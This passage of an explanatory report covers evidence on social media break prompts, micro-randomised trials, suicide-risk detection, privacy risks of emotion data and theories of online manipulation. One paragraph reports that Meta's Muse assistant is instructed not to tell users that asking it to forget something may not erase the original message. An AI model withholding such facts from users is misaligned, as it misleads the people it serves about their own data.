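| Daily time saved on the platform's app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Change in daily time on all phone apps | 9 minutes less | No significant change |

On average, the changes were about as large as if 3.8% of people had said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological programmes such as mindfulness training improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%. The Instagram result was less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes.

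Women aged 18 to 24 may gain more from a break than others. Those who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. People who felt worse at the start of the experiment did not benefit significantly more than the rest.

The experiment's results may not apply to other people or other times. Fewer than 1% of the users Meta invited completed it, and it took place during an election campaign, which may make social media unusually stressful. Participants also knew they were in a study about leaving a platform, which could have affected their answers. Meta employees worked on the study, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and text.

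### Why a prompt would probably do less

Deactivation removed nearly all use of a platform for weeks, whereas a prompt ends one session at most, and the user can return a minute later. If the benefit were proportional to the reduction in use, a reminder that cut use by 1.5 minutes a day, as in TikTok's test, would improve mood by about 0.002 standard deviations. This estimate is rough because it applies a result from Facebook to another app, but nobody would notice a change that small.

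People who cut back on Facebook moved about three quarters of the time they saved to other apps, and people who cut back on Instagram moved all of it. If someone closes Instagram when a reminder appears and opens YouTube, Instagram will count the reminder as a success even though that person is still scrolling.

Wellspent is harder to judge because it saved about as much time as deactivation did. Its users might benefit by a similar amount, but a trial of 70 people was too small to show it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations, a simple trial would need about 4,400 people in each group. Small trials that report a benefit can also exaggerate it. Allcott and colleagues found that, among seven earlier experiments on leaving social media, the largest estimate was 0.47, from a study of only 140 people, while the weighted average was 0.11.

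A well-timed prompt could still do more good than quitting for each minute of use it cuts. Someone who leaves Facebook loses friends' messages along with the arguments, whereas a prompt might remove only the time they would rather have spent differently. Ahmed and colleagues found that people's regret about a session depended more on whether it ran longer than they intended than on its length. They regretted sessions more at night and after using apps for work or study. A reminder based on Leila's intention to look for five minutes might therefore work better than one that appears after an hour.

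### Choosing the moment

Researchers call a program that tries to find such moments a just-in-time adaptive intervention. It changes what help it offers, and when, according to the person's current state and surroundings. *A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions* lists four components, which a break tool for Leila might use as follows:

- **Decision point:** the program considers acting after every 10 minutes of scrolling.
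- **Intervention options:** it can suggest a break, offer a breathing exercise or do nothing.
- **Tailoring variable:** it uses her estimated mood and the time she meant to spend.
- **Decision rule:** it suggests a break if she seems low and has stayed too long.

Estimates of a user's mood may be too unreliable to trigger prompts, since most alerts based on them could be false. Predicting regret is no easier. Ahmed and colleagues tried to predict it from phone and watch data, but by their own standard the predictions were accurate enough to use for only 5 of 19 participants. They conclude that a tool should check whether it works for a particular person before interrupting them.

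Some evidence supports adaptive timing. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study in which people were up to 40% more receptive to health prompts timed by context than to prompts sent at random times. They also report that *Time2Stop* (2024), which adapts its prompts against phone overuse, did better than fixed rules. But people can respond to prompts more often without feeling better. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* reviewed five adaptive mental health programs. Symptoms fell more with these programs than with no treatment, but the difference from non-adaptive programs was not significant.

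### How chance can test a prompt

In a micro-randomised trial, researchers randomise whether a prompt appears each time one could be shown, instead of randomly assigning people to groups as in an ordinary trial. They then compare what happens next with and without the prompt. One person may be randomised hundreds of times in a month.

Sense2Stop, a program for people giving up smoking, ran such a trial using wearable sensors to classify each minute of the day as probably stressed or probably not. The program then randomized whether the person received a stress-management prompt, separately for the two kinds of minute. This design can show whether prompts help more when people are stressed.

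A similar trial could compare mood-triggered, timed and random break prompts on social media. Each morning, participants would be randomly assigned one of the three types for the day. On mood-triggered days, a moment would be eligible for a prompt when the software estimated that the person's mood had dropped. On timed days, a moment would be eligible after every 20 minutes of use. On random days, the software would pick eligible moments at random while the person was scrolling. At each eligible moment, the prompt would have a 50% chance of appearing.

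The researchers would need to send roughly the same number of prompts under each of the three rules, or they might only find that more prompts have more effect. They would record whether people left the app, and also their total phone use over the next hour, since some people might just switch apps. To measure mood, they could ask for a rating before each eligible moment and 10 minutes after it, as *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024) did with stress exercises. They would have to ask the same questions whether or not a prompt appeared, because the questions also interrupt people.

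The table shows invented results for how often people left the app within a minute.

| Rule | Left after a prompt | Left without a prompt | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood-triggered | 40% | 34% | 6 percentage points |
| Timed | 30% | 18% | 12 percentage points |
| Random | 25% | 15% | 10 percentage points |

In this example, people left most often after mood-triggered prompts, but those prompts had the smallest effect because people in a bad mood would often have left without one. A company that published only the first column would recommend the wrong rule. Mood ratings can mislead in the same way, since people at a low point tend to feel better soon whatever the software does.

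The coin tosses would show only immediate effects. To find out whether a rule improves wellbeing over several months, researchers would have to keep each person on one rule and recruit thousands of people.

In *The CAST-framework*, Grüning, Doeninghaus and colleagues (2026) propose a system that could run part of this trial. It would randomise one sec's pauses and could trigger them when a user opens an app, at a scheduled time or when it senses a particular state. They have not yet deployed the full system. In a simulation with 16,092 randomised moments, their analysis recovered almost exactly the effect they had built in, which is a useful check on the method but not evidence about real users.

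### The closest existing comparisons

No published trial appears to have compared mood-triggered, timed and random break prompts on social media. The closest one tested the content of prompts, not their timing. In *MindShift*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave 25 people an app that asked, when they opened a distracting app out of habit, whether they felt stressed, bored or neither. A language model then wrote a message to suit their answer. Someone stressed late at night might get encouragement or a suggestion to look at the sky.

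Over five weeks, people accepted these mood-based messages 22.5% more often than a fixed reminder. They accepted messages that a language model wrote without knowing their mood 17.8% more often than the reminder, so most of the gain came from the varied, personal wording. Compared with the reminder, the mood-based messages reduced time in the apps more (9.8% against 2.4%), but the messages written without mood information reduced app openings slightly more (14.4% against 12.1%). The results suggest that a good message can help, unlike the generic one in the one sec experiment, but they give only modest support for including mood.

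In a pilot study of mental health support, people with depressive symptoms received prompts to contact friends or family. According to *New paper in JMIR Mental Health on Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, they found the prompts more helpful and better timed after reporting that they needed support than after their distress had risen. This suggests that people don't always want help when they are upset.

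Two studies with wearables compared prompts triggered by changes in heart rhythm with random ones. Stress and rumination fell after the exercises with both kinds of prompt, but the triggered ones had a stronger effect on heart rhythm. *Addressing mental health* (2026), a micro-randomised trial of short exercises, found signs that practising acceptance of one's feelings helped more when distress was higher. Mood may therefore be more useful for choosing which exercise to offer than for deciding when someone should stop scrolling.

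### Detecting suicide risk and alerting others

Suicide-risk software scores posts, searches or chat messages for signs of danger, and a high enough score triggers a response. The mildest response is to show the person a helpline number. In more serious cases, the company may ask a human reviewer to read the text, and the reviewer may then contact a parent or the emergency services.

Facebook began using such software widely in 2017. It analysed comments as well as posts, because friends who write "Are you OK?" may have noticed something the post does not state. Mark Zuckerberg said in November 2018 that the company had helped emergency workers reach about 3,500 people in a year. This figure does not show how many of them were in danger, what happened to them afterwards or how many others the system missed.

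In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's. If its software finds signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team reviews the case and can notify the parents. OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. Meta gives supervising parents broader but less urgent information: a list of the topics their teenager has discussed with its chatbot in the past week.

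The evidence is better for prompts that help people use a crisis service. In a 2019 trial, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied users of the peer-support app Koko whose posts a classifier had flagged as signs of a crisis. All received details of crisis services, but a randomly chosen group also answered questions about what might stop them from using one and got a response to their concerns. This group was 23% more likely to report using a service. Only 41% of participants answered the follow-up a few hours later, and the trial did not measure whether the prompts made anyone safer.

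Missed cases can be fatal. Some people never write about their plans, and others use jokes or coded language that the software does not recognise. A company can also detect danger and fail to act. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that its systems had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm without ending the conversations or alerting anyone. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death.

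False alarms also do harm. An unexpected visit from the police can be frightening and occasionally dangerous. A hostile parent may learn from an alert about a teenager's sexuality or secret relationship, and an abusive parent may learn that the child has been asking for help. Teenagers who learn that their messages can trigger an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot, and some may have nobody else they are willing to tell.

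False alarms are hard to avoid because only a small share of users are in crisis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, if a detector caught 95% of these users and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, only about 3% of the users it flagged would be true cases.

How much evidence a platform needs therefore depends on how it responds. Showing a helpline number to someone who does not need it does little harm, so weak evidence is enough. Calling the police or a parent requires much stronger evidence, and usually a human judgement. Human reviewers can dismiss many false alarms before anyone else sees them, but to do so they have to read some of the most private things that users have written.

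## What does emotion data reveal, and who can obtain it?

A record that links a person's feelings to what they were viewing can suggest things they have told nobody, such as an illness, their sexuality or their politics. It can also show when they are easiest to influence. Companies have passed such data to advertisers, hackers have stolen it, and at least one court has ordered its disclosure. Storing the record only on the user's device prevents most of these kinds of access but does not stop a platform from estimating the user's feelings from activity it already records.

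### Why the link reveals more than either part

A person's viewing history and mood log can together suggest how they might vote, even when neither would alone. Suppose Leila and her brother watch the same politician's speech online. Their viewing histories are identical, but their mood logs record that Leila felt pleased at 8:40 PM and her brother felt angry. Someone with only the logs would not know that they were reacting to the speech.

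The same can happen with health. Leila's history contains several friends' pregnancy announcements, as many people's do, and her mood log contains several low evenings, which could have many causes. If the low moods usually follow the announcements, someone with both records might guess that she has had a miscarriage or is struggling to conceive. Her reactions could also hint at her sexuality if she consistently enjoys pictures of men or of women, and an advertiser who knew she often felt lonely after midnight would know when to approach her.

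Activity data can reveal a lot even without a record of feelings. In 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues used the Facebook likes of about 58,000 US volunteers to predict private traits. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time, although few of the gay users had liked anything explicitly about being gay. It distinguished a Democrat from a Republican 85% of the time. In 2018, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues compared the Facebook posts and medical records of 683 hospital patients who had agreed to share both. Using posts written before any diagnosis, their model distinguished a patient who would be diagnosed with depression from one who would not about 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

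These figures describe choices between two people. A company that used such a model to search a whole population for a rare trait would wrongly pick out many people, just as Leila's detector produced mostly false alerts. Neither study tested how much a record of reactions would add. The example of the speech suggests it would add most when people view the same things for different reasons.

Inaccurate emotion data can still harm people. If software misreads someone's concentration as sadness and an insurer then treats them as depressed, they may pay more for insurance because of a condition they do not have, and they may never find out why.

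### Agreeing to a viewing history

People usually agree to the collection of particular data, not to every conclusion a company might later draw from it. If someone lets a video site keep their viewing history, the site can later train a model to estimate their mood from it without needing camera access or sending them a new request. Refusing to turn on a webcam would not stop a system like the one Jain and colleagues designed, which needs only data on scrolling, viewing and interactions.

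The privacy risk grows over time because a company can run new models on old records. A person who posted about a difficult year in 2015 could not have considered what a language model might infer from those posts in 2026. Withholding information also gives a person limited protection. Once enough volunteers have supplied both their likes and their political views, a model can estimate the politics of people who shared only their likes.

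Information can be just as hard to take back. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined the internal instructions of Muse, a personal assistant that can read its users' email and messages. Users can tell Muse to forget something it has learned, but this may not erase the message in which they mentioned it, and the instructions tell Muse not to point this out.

### People who never agreed to anything

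Cameras and microphones also record people who have not chosen to use the tool. Leila's webcam may photograph a flatmate behind her, and a microphone used to analyse her voice will pick up the person she is talking to. Even if the software analyses only Leila's emotions, it first has to process the sound or picture to work out which person she is.

Smart glasses make the problem worse because wearers take them into other people's homes and workplaces. According to Fortune (2026), a lawsuit over Meta's glasses objects to strangers seeing footage of people changing clothes and using the bathroom. Contractors may review pictures and videos that wearers share with Meta's AI, after Meta filters them to remove identifying information. Meta was also reportedly testing prototypes that would record sound continuously and take photographs every few seconds.

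A tool can collect information about bystanders without a camera. TIME found that Muse updates its notes every hour on its users and the people they mention, including people who don't use it. The notes cover disputes and "tensions and alliances" within a social group. Meta did not dispute the findings and described the information about others as something users choose to share, but those other people have not made that choice. Naidu (2025) points out in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's privacy policy now also covers information that others give Meta's AI about a user.

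A record of someone's reactions to social media also involves the people who wrote the posts. If Leila's dashboard shows that she frowns whenever her cousin posts, anyone who obtains that data learns something about the cousin as well.

### What social media users say

For *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*, Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 US social media users for an average of 106 minutes each. All had recently posted about both good and bad experiences, such as a new job or the end of a relationship. The researchers asked them to imagine that the platform had used their data to infer how they felt when they posted.

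Most disliked the idea. They considered emotions more intimate than other personal data, and one compared them to "therapist notes". Some objected that nobody had asked their permission. Others disliked that they couldn't correct a misunderstanding as they could in a conversation with a friend. For some, the purpose mattered, especially if the estimate reached someone with power over them, while others considered such estimates an invasion of privacy whatever the purpose. Several were more uncomfortable with predictions of future feelings than with estimates of current ones.

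Four of the 13 were not entirely uncomfortable. One thought people make assumptions about each other all the time, but she still wanted to know how the software reached its predictions. Another said it did not really bother her because she posted nothing radical, but she also compared secret emotion detection to having cameras inside her house. Her answers suggest that a single survey question about comfort could miss mixed views like hers.

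Many participants expected to post less, write more vaguely or leave the platform if they knew it was detecting their emotions. People often overestimate how much they will change their behaviour, and one participant said she had too many friends on Facebook to give it up. But if even some did become more guarded, they might get less support from friends, and the software would have fewer honest posts to analyse.

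The participants were not typical of the public. Only one was a man, most had been to college, and several already worried about privacy. Andalibi and Buss also cite Andrew McStay's national UK survey, which found that 50.6% of people were uncomfortable with emotion recognition. Another 30.6% were comfortable if the data were anonymous, and only 8.2% were comfortable with data linked to them personally. The survey predates the spread of AI chatbots, so attitudes may have changed in either direction.

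### Accurate readings can be less welcome

More accurate software may not reduce people's objections to emotion recognition. Grill and Andalibi (2022), in *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, found that many of the social media users they interviewed were uncomfortable specifically with accurate readings. Some saw them as a threat to their agency and personal growth, and valued being able to remain ambiguous. For example, someone who is still deciding how to feel about a new relationship may not want a platform to tell them what they feel.

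The interviewees disagreed about whether such accuracy was possible. Some assumed that emotion recognition must be accurate because it used AI. Others doubted that any technology could observe what a person feels. People who assume the technology is accurate may accept wrong labels too readily, as the participants in the random mood meter experiment did.

They also considered platforms' current explanations inadequate. They wanted to know how the technology worked and what companies used it for, so that they could challenge its results and think more carefully about what they did online. One drawback is that knowing about the software may make people write more vaguely. But withholding that information to keep them writing openly would take away their chance to object.

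### Meta's patent application for an all-day mood log

In July 2026, news sites reported on a Meta patent application for a system that estimates emotions from speech. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Meta filed the application in December 2025 and that it became public on 2 July. Meta has not announced a product that uses the system, and companies often apply for patents on ideas they never build.

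The system would record a user's speech through a device such as a phone, a pair of smart glasses or a home speaker. It would transcribe the words, and a model would analyse them along with the tone, pace, sighs and laughter. The system would then attach the estimated emotion to the time, place and activity. It would show each estimate with the words behind it, so "angry" might appear beside the user's harsh remark. It would also build a summary over a day or a month. In one example, the user learns that they sigh most often before bed and are happiest with friends.

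The application also covers data on which posts the user views or likes, how long they spend on screens and how quickly they switch apps. A product with all these features would therefore create the kind of link described above and add the user's location and recorded words to it. The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026) reports that the system could also relate mood to when someone takes medication. That might help a patient and a doctor judge a treatment, but anyone else with access would learn that the person was taking the medication.

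Meta presents the idea partly as fitness coaching, but The Hacker News points out that the three independent claims, which define the invention most broadly, cover emotional analysis without any coaching. Some versions would estimate emotions on the user's device, while others would keep logs on servers. A Meta spokesperson said the company often files patents to disclose "concepts that may or may not be implemented."

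### How advertising software passes data on

The best-documented leaks have come from software that companies added to their own apps and websites. A company can check whether its adverts work by installing a small program from an advertising platform. The program sends the platform data on what visitors do, and the platform matches those visitors to their accounts on that platform.

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had given Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo the email and internet addresses of people looking for therapy, along with information from its sign-up questionnaire. The questionnaire asked about matters such as depression and suicidal thoughts, and the company had promised to keep the answers private. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing.

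According to the commission, BetterHelp uploaded more than 7 million email addresses to Facebook in 2017 and 2018, and Facebook matched more than 4 million of them to its users. BetterHelp had first hashed the addresses, which means running each one through a formula that turns it into a string of characters. Facebook could still identify its users by running their addresses through the same formula and looking for identical strings. Appearing on the list was a sign that someone had sought therapy, so Facebook could learn something private without reading a questionnaire.

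Flo, an app for tracking periods and pregnancy, sent information through similar tools from Facebook, Google and the analytics company Flurry. The app reported users' actions as "events", and some event names alone revealed what a user had done, such as choosing a week of pregnancy. Flo settled with the Federal Trade Commission in 2021. In a separate class action, a California jury found in August 2025 that Meta had violated a state privacy law by collecting the data, which Meta denied.

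Google, Flo and Flurry settled their part of that case for a total of $59.5 million. The settlement covers people who used the app between November 2016 and February 2019, according to Money Talks News' *Flo App Users Eligible for $59.5M Settlement Payment. How to Claim* (2026). Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports that the judge said he would approve it. Compensation would reach the earliest users about a decade after the app shared their data, and it cannot undo that disclosure.

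Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that a judge in another ongoing case allowed four groups of Facebook users to sue Meta together over tracking tools on healthcare providers' websites. The ruling does not decide whether their allegations are true.

A mood tracker with the same kind of advertising software could leak data in the same way. An event called "logged_sad" would reveal the user's mood even if the diary text never left the phone.

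### Sale, theft and court orders

Some companies sell mental health data directly. Joanne Kim, a researcher at Duke University, contacted 37 data brokers and reported in 2023 that 11 were willing to sell information about people with conditions such as depression or anxiety. Some offered names and addresses. Buyers do not need to know how a broker obtained the data, and the people it describes are usually unaware that it exists.

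Theft can do more immediate harm. In October 2020, a hacker who had stolen the records of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, began blackmailing patients individually. The hacker also published therapists' notes online, exposing personal information that patients couldn't replace as they could a stolen password.

Courts can require people or companies to hand over records. In 2010, two women who had accused a supervisor of sexual harassment sought compensation for emotional distress from their employer, Simply Storage. A federal court in Indiana ordered the disclosure of their social media posts and messages that related to "any emotion, feeling, or mental state" during the relevant period. The employer's lawyers could then look for signs that the women had been happy or had other reasons to be upset. A mood log would have made this search much easier, and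 if it had wrongly recorded a smile as happiness, the error might have counted against them.

A lawyer or police officer can also demand records from the company that runs a tool, and the user may not find out until later, if ever. A company that promises to delete data may have to keep it if a court orders it to. In 2025, a court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and the order lasted several months.

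### Employers and changes of purpose

The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are among the companies interested in collecting data on workers' emotions. As with Meta's application, a patent shows interest but doesn't prove use. An employer could also get such data indirectly, by giving staff a wellbeing app and receiving reports from its maker. Staff may find it hard to refuse an app that their manager recommends, and someone whose scores worsen might reasonably worry about their chances of promotion.

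Data can also reach new users within the organisation that collected it, or be shared outside it for a purpose that nobody expected. Crisis Text Line, a US charity, counsels people in distress by text message. In January 2022, Politico reported that the charity had shared anonymised conversations with Loris, a company it had founded to make customer-service software. The charity said that users had agreed to this in its terms of service, but people who text a crisis line are in a poor position to study those terms. The charity stopped sharing the data within days.

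Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with Meta AI, which had more than a billion monthly users, to choose the posts and adverts they saw. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may see adverts for hiking boots. Users can adjust their advertising preferences but cannot opt out of this use of their conversations, according to Nusca (2025) in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*.

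Meta says it does not show adverts based on conversations about certain topics, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. Mood is not on its list. A conversation about a diagnosis of depression would presumably count as health, but it is less clear whether the exclusion would cover someone writing that they were lonely after a break-up or bored with their job. Meta does not mention estimating emotions in the announcement, but it could show adverts for dating apps based on the word "break-up", without emotion recognition.

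Meta has made a narrower promise that it does not share Muse data with its advertising system. Outsiders can do little to check such promises. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that jurors found 26 wilful lies by Meta, on subjects including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation. The verdict is a reason to prefer tools that do not require users to rely on such promises, though it does not show that the promise about Muse is false.

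### Keeping the estimate on the device

With on-device processing, the user's own phone or computer estimates emotion from the picture, sound or text. The raw signals need not leave the device, so the developer cannot sell them, lose them in a breach or hand them to a court. This also keeps bystanders' faces and voices from being sent to a company.

Emotion estimates can leak even when an app analyses the face on the phone, because it might then upload the word "sad" or include it in a cloud backup. Anyone who can unlock the phone can read a diary stored there, and so can other software with enough access. Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, reports that Meta employees complained internally that Muse had read Signal chats and posted bank balances. Meta called the incidents isolated. Signal encrypts messages as they travel between phones, but this does not protect them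 from another program that can read them at one end.

An emotion estimate made on the device can also be revealed by what the device does next. If Leila's phone detects sadness and asks the platform for calmer posts, the platform can guess that she is sad. In the safest design, the phone would download the same posts whatever her mood and rearrange them itself.

People may also object to local processing, because it keeps recordings away from the company but still lets software judge their voice. Amazon's Halo wristband, launched in 2020, analysed the tone of its wearer's voice. Halo processed the recordings on the phone and then deleted them, according to The Hacker News, but a US senator still called on regulators to examine the product. Amazon discontinued Halo in 2023 but did not cite privacy concerns.

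### Discarding raw signals and keeping only summaries

A tool can delete each picture or recording after making an estimate, as BrowZen does, so that nobody can later steal it or use it to train another model. Nebula's *Google patents wearable that tracks social time without storing audio* describes on-device software that uses sound and the wearer's pulse to work out whether the wearer is speaking. That could help to exclude bystanders without keeping their words.

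But deleting the photographs leaves the emotion labels, which may be the most revealing part of the data. It also removes the evidence needed to challenge a wrong label. If Leila's dashboard shows "angry" at 9:14 PM and the photograph has been deleted, she cannot show that she was squinting at a recipe.

Summaries go further by removing individual moments. A monthly total might show that Leila felt worse after political posts without recording which posts she saw or when. She would lose some useful detail, such as which account to mute. Someone who compares totals over time can still detect a single event. If her total of "angry" labels rose from 14 yesterday to 17 today, she got three in between.

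Averages for groups have the same weakness. Suppose an employer sees only the average stress score of a ten-person team, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average is 4.0. One person leaves, and the average for the other nine is 3.5. If nobody else's score has changed, the employer can work out the missing one:

(10 × 4.0) − (9 × 3.5) = 8.5

A stress report can reveal that a particular employee was highly stressed without naming anyone. Refusing to report on small teams helps, but an employer can still learn this about someone who leaves a large department by comparing the department's totals before and after the departure.

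### Federated learning

Federated learning lets many devices improve a shared model without uploading their users' raw data. A server sends the current model to each phone. The phone trains it on the user's own examples, such as messages the user has labelled with a mood, and returns only the changes to the model's numbers. The server averages the changes from many phones and sends out an improved model.

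These changes can reveal the training examples that produced them. A simple model might store one number for each word, with higher numbers for more pleasant words. If Leila's phone trains it on one message that includes "divorce", only the numbers for "divorce" and the other words in that message will change. The direction of the change shows whether the message was more or less pleasant than the model predicted. Larger models mix this information together, but in 2019 Ligeng Zhu and colleagues showed that it was sometimes possible to reconstruct whole pictures and sentences from a model's changes.

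Secure aggregation reduces this risk by letting the server see only the sum of many phones' changes to the model. The finished model may still memorise unusual examples. Federated learning also protects people only during training, so a platform could train a mood detector without collecting anyone's diary and then run it on everyone's posts.

Muse uses a looser form of sharing than federated learning, in which its assistants share written lessons instead of changes to a model. TIME found that the assistants remove names and other identifying details before passing on lessons, such as when reminders are most persuasive, to improve the product. A lesson that describes an unusual situation may still identify the person after the name is removed.

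### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds randomness to data or statistics so that nobody can learn much about any one person from the result. Suppose an app's developer wants to know how many users felt low last night. Each phone tosses a virtual coin. On heads, it reports the user's true answer. On tails, it tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the user felt.

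Someone who felt low will report "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who did not will report it 25% of the time. If 35% of 10,000 phones report "yes", the developer can estimate the true share:

(35% − 25%) ÷ (75% − 25%) = 20%

With that many phones, the estimate will usually be within about two percentage points of the truth. The developer learns much less about Leila. If she reports "yes", the chance that she felt low rises from 20% to about 43%, so she can still plausibly deny it.

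The general definition sets a limit on how much a person's data can affect the probability of any result:

Probability of a result with one version of the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability of the same result with any other version

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. In the coin example, a reported "yes" is at most three times as likely with one true answer as with the other, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

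The protection weakens each time a person answers. If Leila feels low every night for a month and her phone tosses new coins each time, it will report "yes" about 22 or 23 times out of 30, while someone who never felt low would average seven or eight. The ε values for separate answers add up, so a careful developer would limit how many answers each person gives. Alternatively, a platform could collect the true answers and add randomness only to the totals it publishes. Those totals would be more accurate, but the platform would see each person's true answers.

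Differential privacy also cannot provide the personal feedback Leila wants, because the randomness hides how she felt. Its best use is for research on groups, but the results can still affect her. If a platform learns from differentially private statistics that election arguments anger most people in her area, it can apply that finding to her without knowing anything about her own moods.

### One tool, two owners

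Suppose two companies offer Leila the same dashboard, with the same webcam and labels. One program runs entirely on her laptop and deletes each photograph. The social media platform runs the other program and stores the results with the rest of her account.

| Question | Local version | Platform version |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the photographs? | Nobody, once the program deletes them | The platform, and perhaps its contractors |
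| Who can read the mood record? | Leila and anyone who can open her laptop | The platform and anyone it shares the record with |
| What could a hacker steal? | One person's record, for each laptop broken into | Possibly millions of records at once |
| Who would receive a court order? | Leila | Leila or the platform |
| How could the purpose change? | Through a software update | Through a change of policy, even for old data |
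| How could the labels improve? | From Leila's own corrections | From many users' corrections |

The local version is safer in most of these respects, but only if it works as described. Leila can partly test this by disconnecting the laptop from the internet and checking whether the dashboard still runs. Outside experts could inspect the code and monitor what data it sends. ShuffleMe users, by contrast, had to trust the company's statement that it deleted their data from its server.

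The platform could narrow the gap by encrypting her record with a key that only she holds. TIME reported in October 2026 that Meta planned to offer encryption that would prevent even Meta from reading Muse data, but had not yet done so. A platform that cannot read a record cannot use it for advertising or to improve its labels, so it gives up some of the tool's commercial value.

Even a perfect local tool protects only the data it generates. The platform still records which posts Leila saw, how long she looked at them and whether she replied. If she uses her dashboard to decide whom to mute, the platform records the muting too. It cannot detect her frown at the election argument, but it may infer from her four replies that she was angry.

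The local version is also risky if she shares the laptop. A controlling partner who knows her password could see which messages made her happy and whose pictures she lingered over. A separate account on a remote server might be safer for her than a file on the laptop, and a tool that kept no history would be safer than either.

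## Can a platform use emotion data to manipulate its users?

A platform that can estimate how people feel could use the estimate to manipulate them, though outsiders have little evidence of how often this happens or how well it works. Experiments show that changing a feed can shift people's feelings slightly, at least briefly. A leaked Facebook document described detecting moments when teenagers felt insecure, and a former executive has testified that the company shared such information with advertisers. Facebook denied using it to target adverts, and no campaign results have become public.

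### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. They contrast it with persuasion and coercion, which are both open. A persuader offers people reasons or incentives and leaves the choice to them. A coercer removes every acceptable alternative, but people still know what is happening. A manipulator gets people to act without understanding why.

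On Susser and colleagues' account, manipulation doesn't have to involve a lie or a bad outcome. Suppose a woman plans to spend the evening drinking, although she agrees she shouldn't. Her friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she stays sober. Susser and colleagues say the friends have manipulated her, because she unknowingly acted out their plan. If they had openly shown her cocktails instead, they would only have tempted her.

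The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define, since nobody knows everything that influences them. Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on reasonable assumptions. Smokers can guess why a cigarette packet carries a frightening picture, but they would have reason to feel manipulated if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the picture to make them drink instead. Similarly, most people probably assume that a social media feed is meant to interest them, but far fewer would assume that it depends on how sad they seem.

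To prove manipulation, an investigator would have to show that a hidden influence changed someone's decision, which is often impossible. Susser and colleagues therefore judge practices by whether a reasonable person would expect them to manipulate people. They look for influence that is hidden, exploits a weakness and targets particular individuals. Only the first feature is essential, but close targeting makes a practice more worrying because it is likely to work better.

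### Influence that people can see

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation does not have to be hidden. In one example, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In an online version, a marketing expert approaching 30 sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, yet she starts to doubt her decision not to have children.

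Klenk defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. A person acts manipulatively if they try to make someone do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reasons that person may have for it. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness but later preferred "indifference" because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan meticulously.

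Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, a seller who plays on a car buyer's pride is no longer manipulating him once he notices, although the seller has done nothing differently. This requirement could make victims seem responsible for failing to spot a trick, and could encourage governments to educate users instead of restraining companies. The objection is weaker against Susser and colleagues' idea of manipulative practices, because they judge a practice by its strategy and not by whether one person sees through it.

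The weakness of Klenk's account is its breadth. Under it, much ordinary selling counts as manipulation, and so does a parent's trick for getting a small child to bed. Klenk accepts this and does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, but this position leaves open which kinds are wrong.

### An advert, a feed and a break prompt

Suppose a platform estimates that Leila is sad and shows her an advert for an expensive skin cream. Susser and colleagues would call this a manipulative practice, because the platform exploits her low mood and she does not know why the advert appeared at that moment. If the advert carried a label saying "You are seeing this because you seem sad", and she read it and bought the cream anyway, they would probably say she had given in to an open temptation. Klenk could still call it manipulation if the advertiser chose the moment only because sad people buy more.

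The estimate would not have to be very accurate to be useful to an advertiser. Suppose the platform detected sadness as accurately as Leila's earlier detector found distressing posts, and she was sad 5% of the time. About 17% of the adverts it triggered would reach her when she was sad. That is too low for a useful warning, but it is more than three times the rate from choosing moments at random, and a wasted advert costs very little. Farina suggests in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that poor emotion recognition makes manipulation less efficient, partly because the manipulator cannot tell whether it has worked, but an advertiser can check sales instead.

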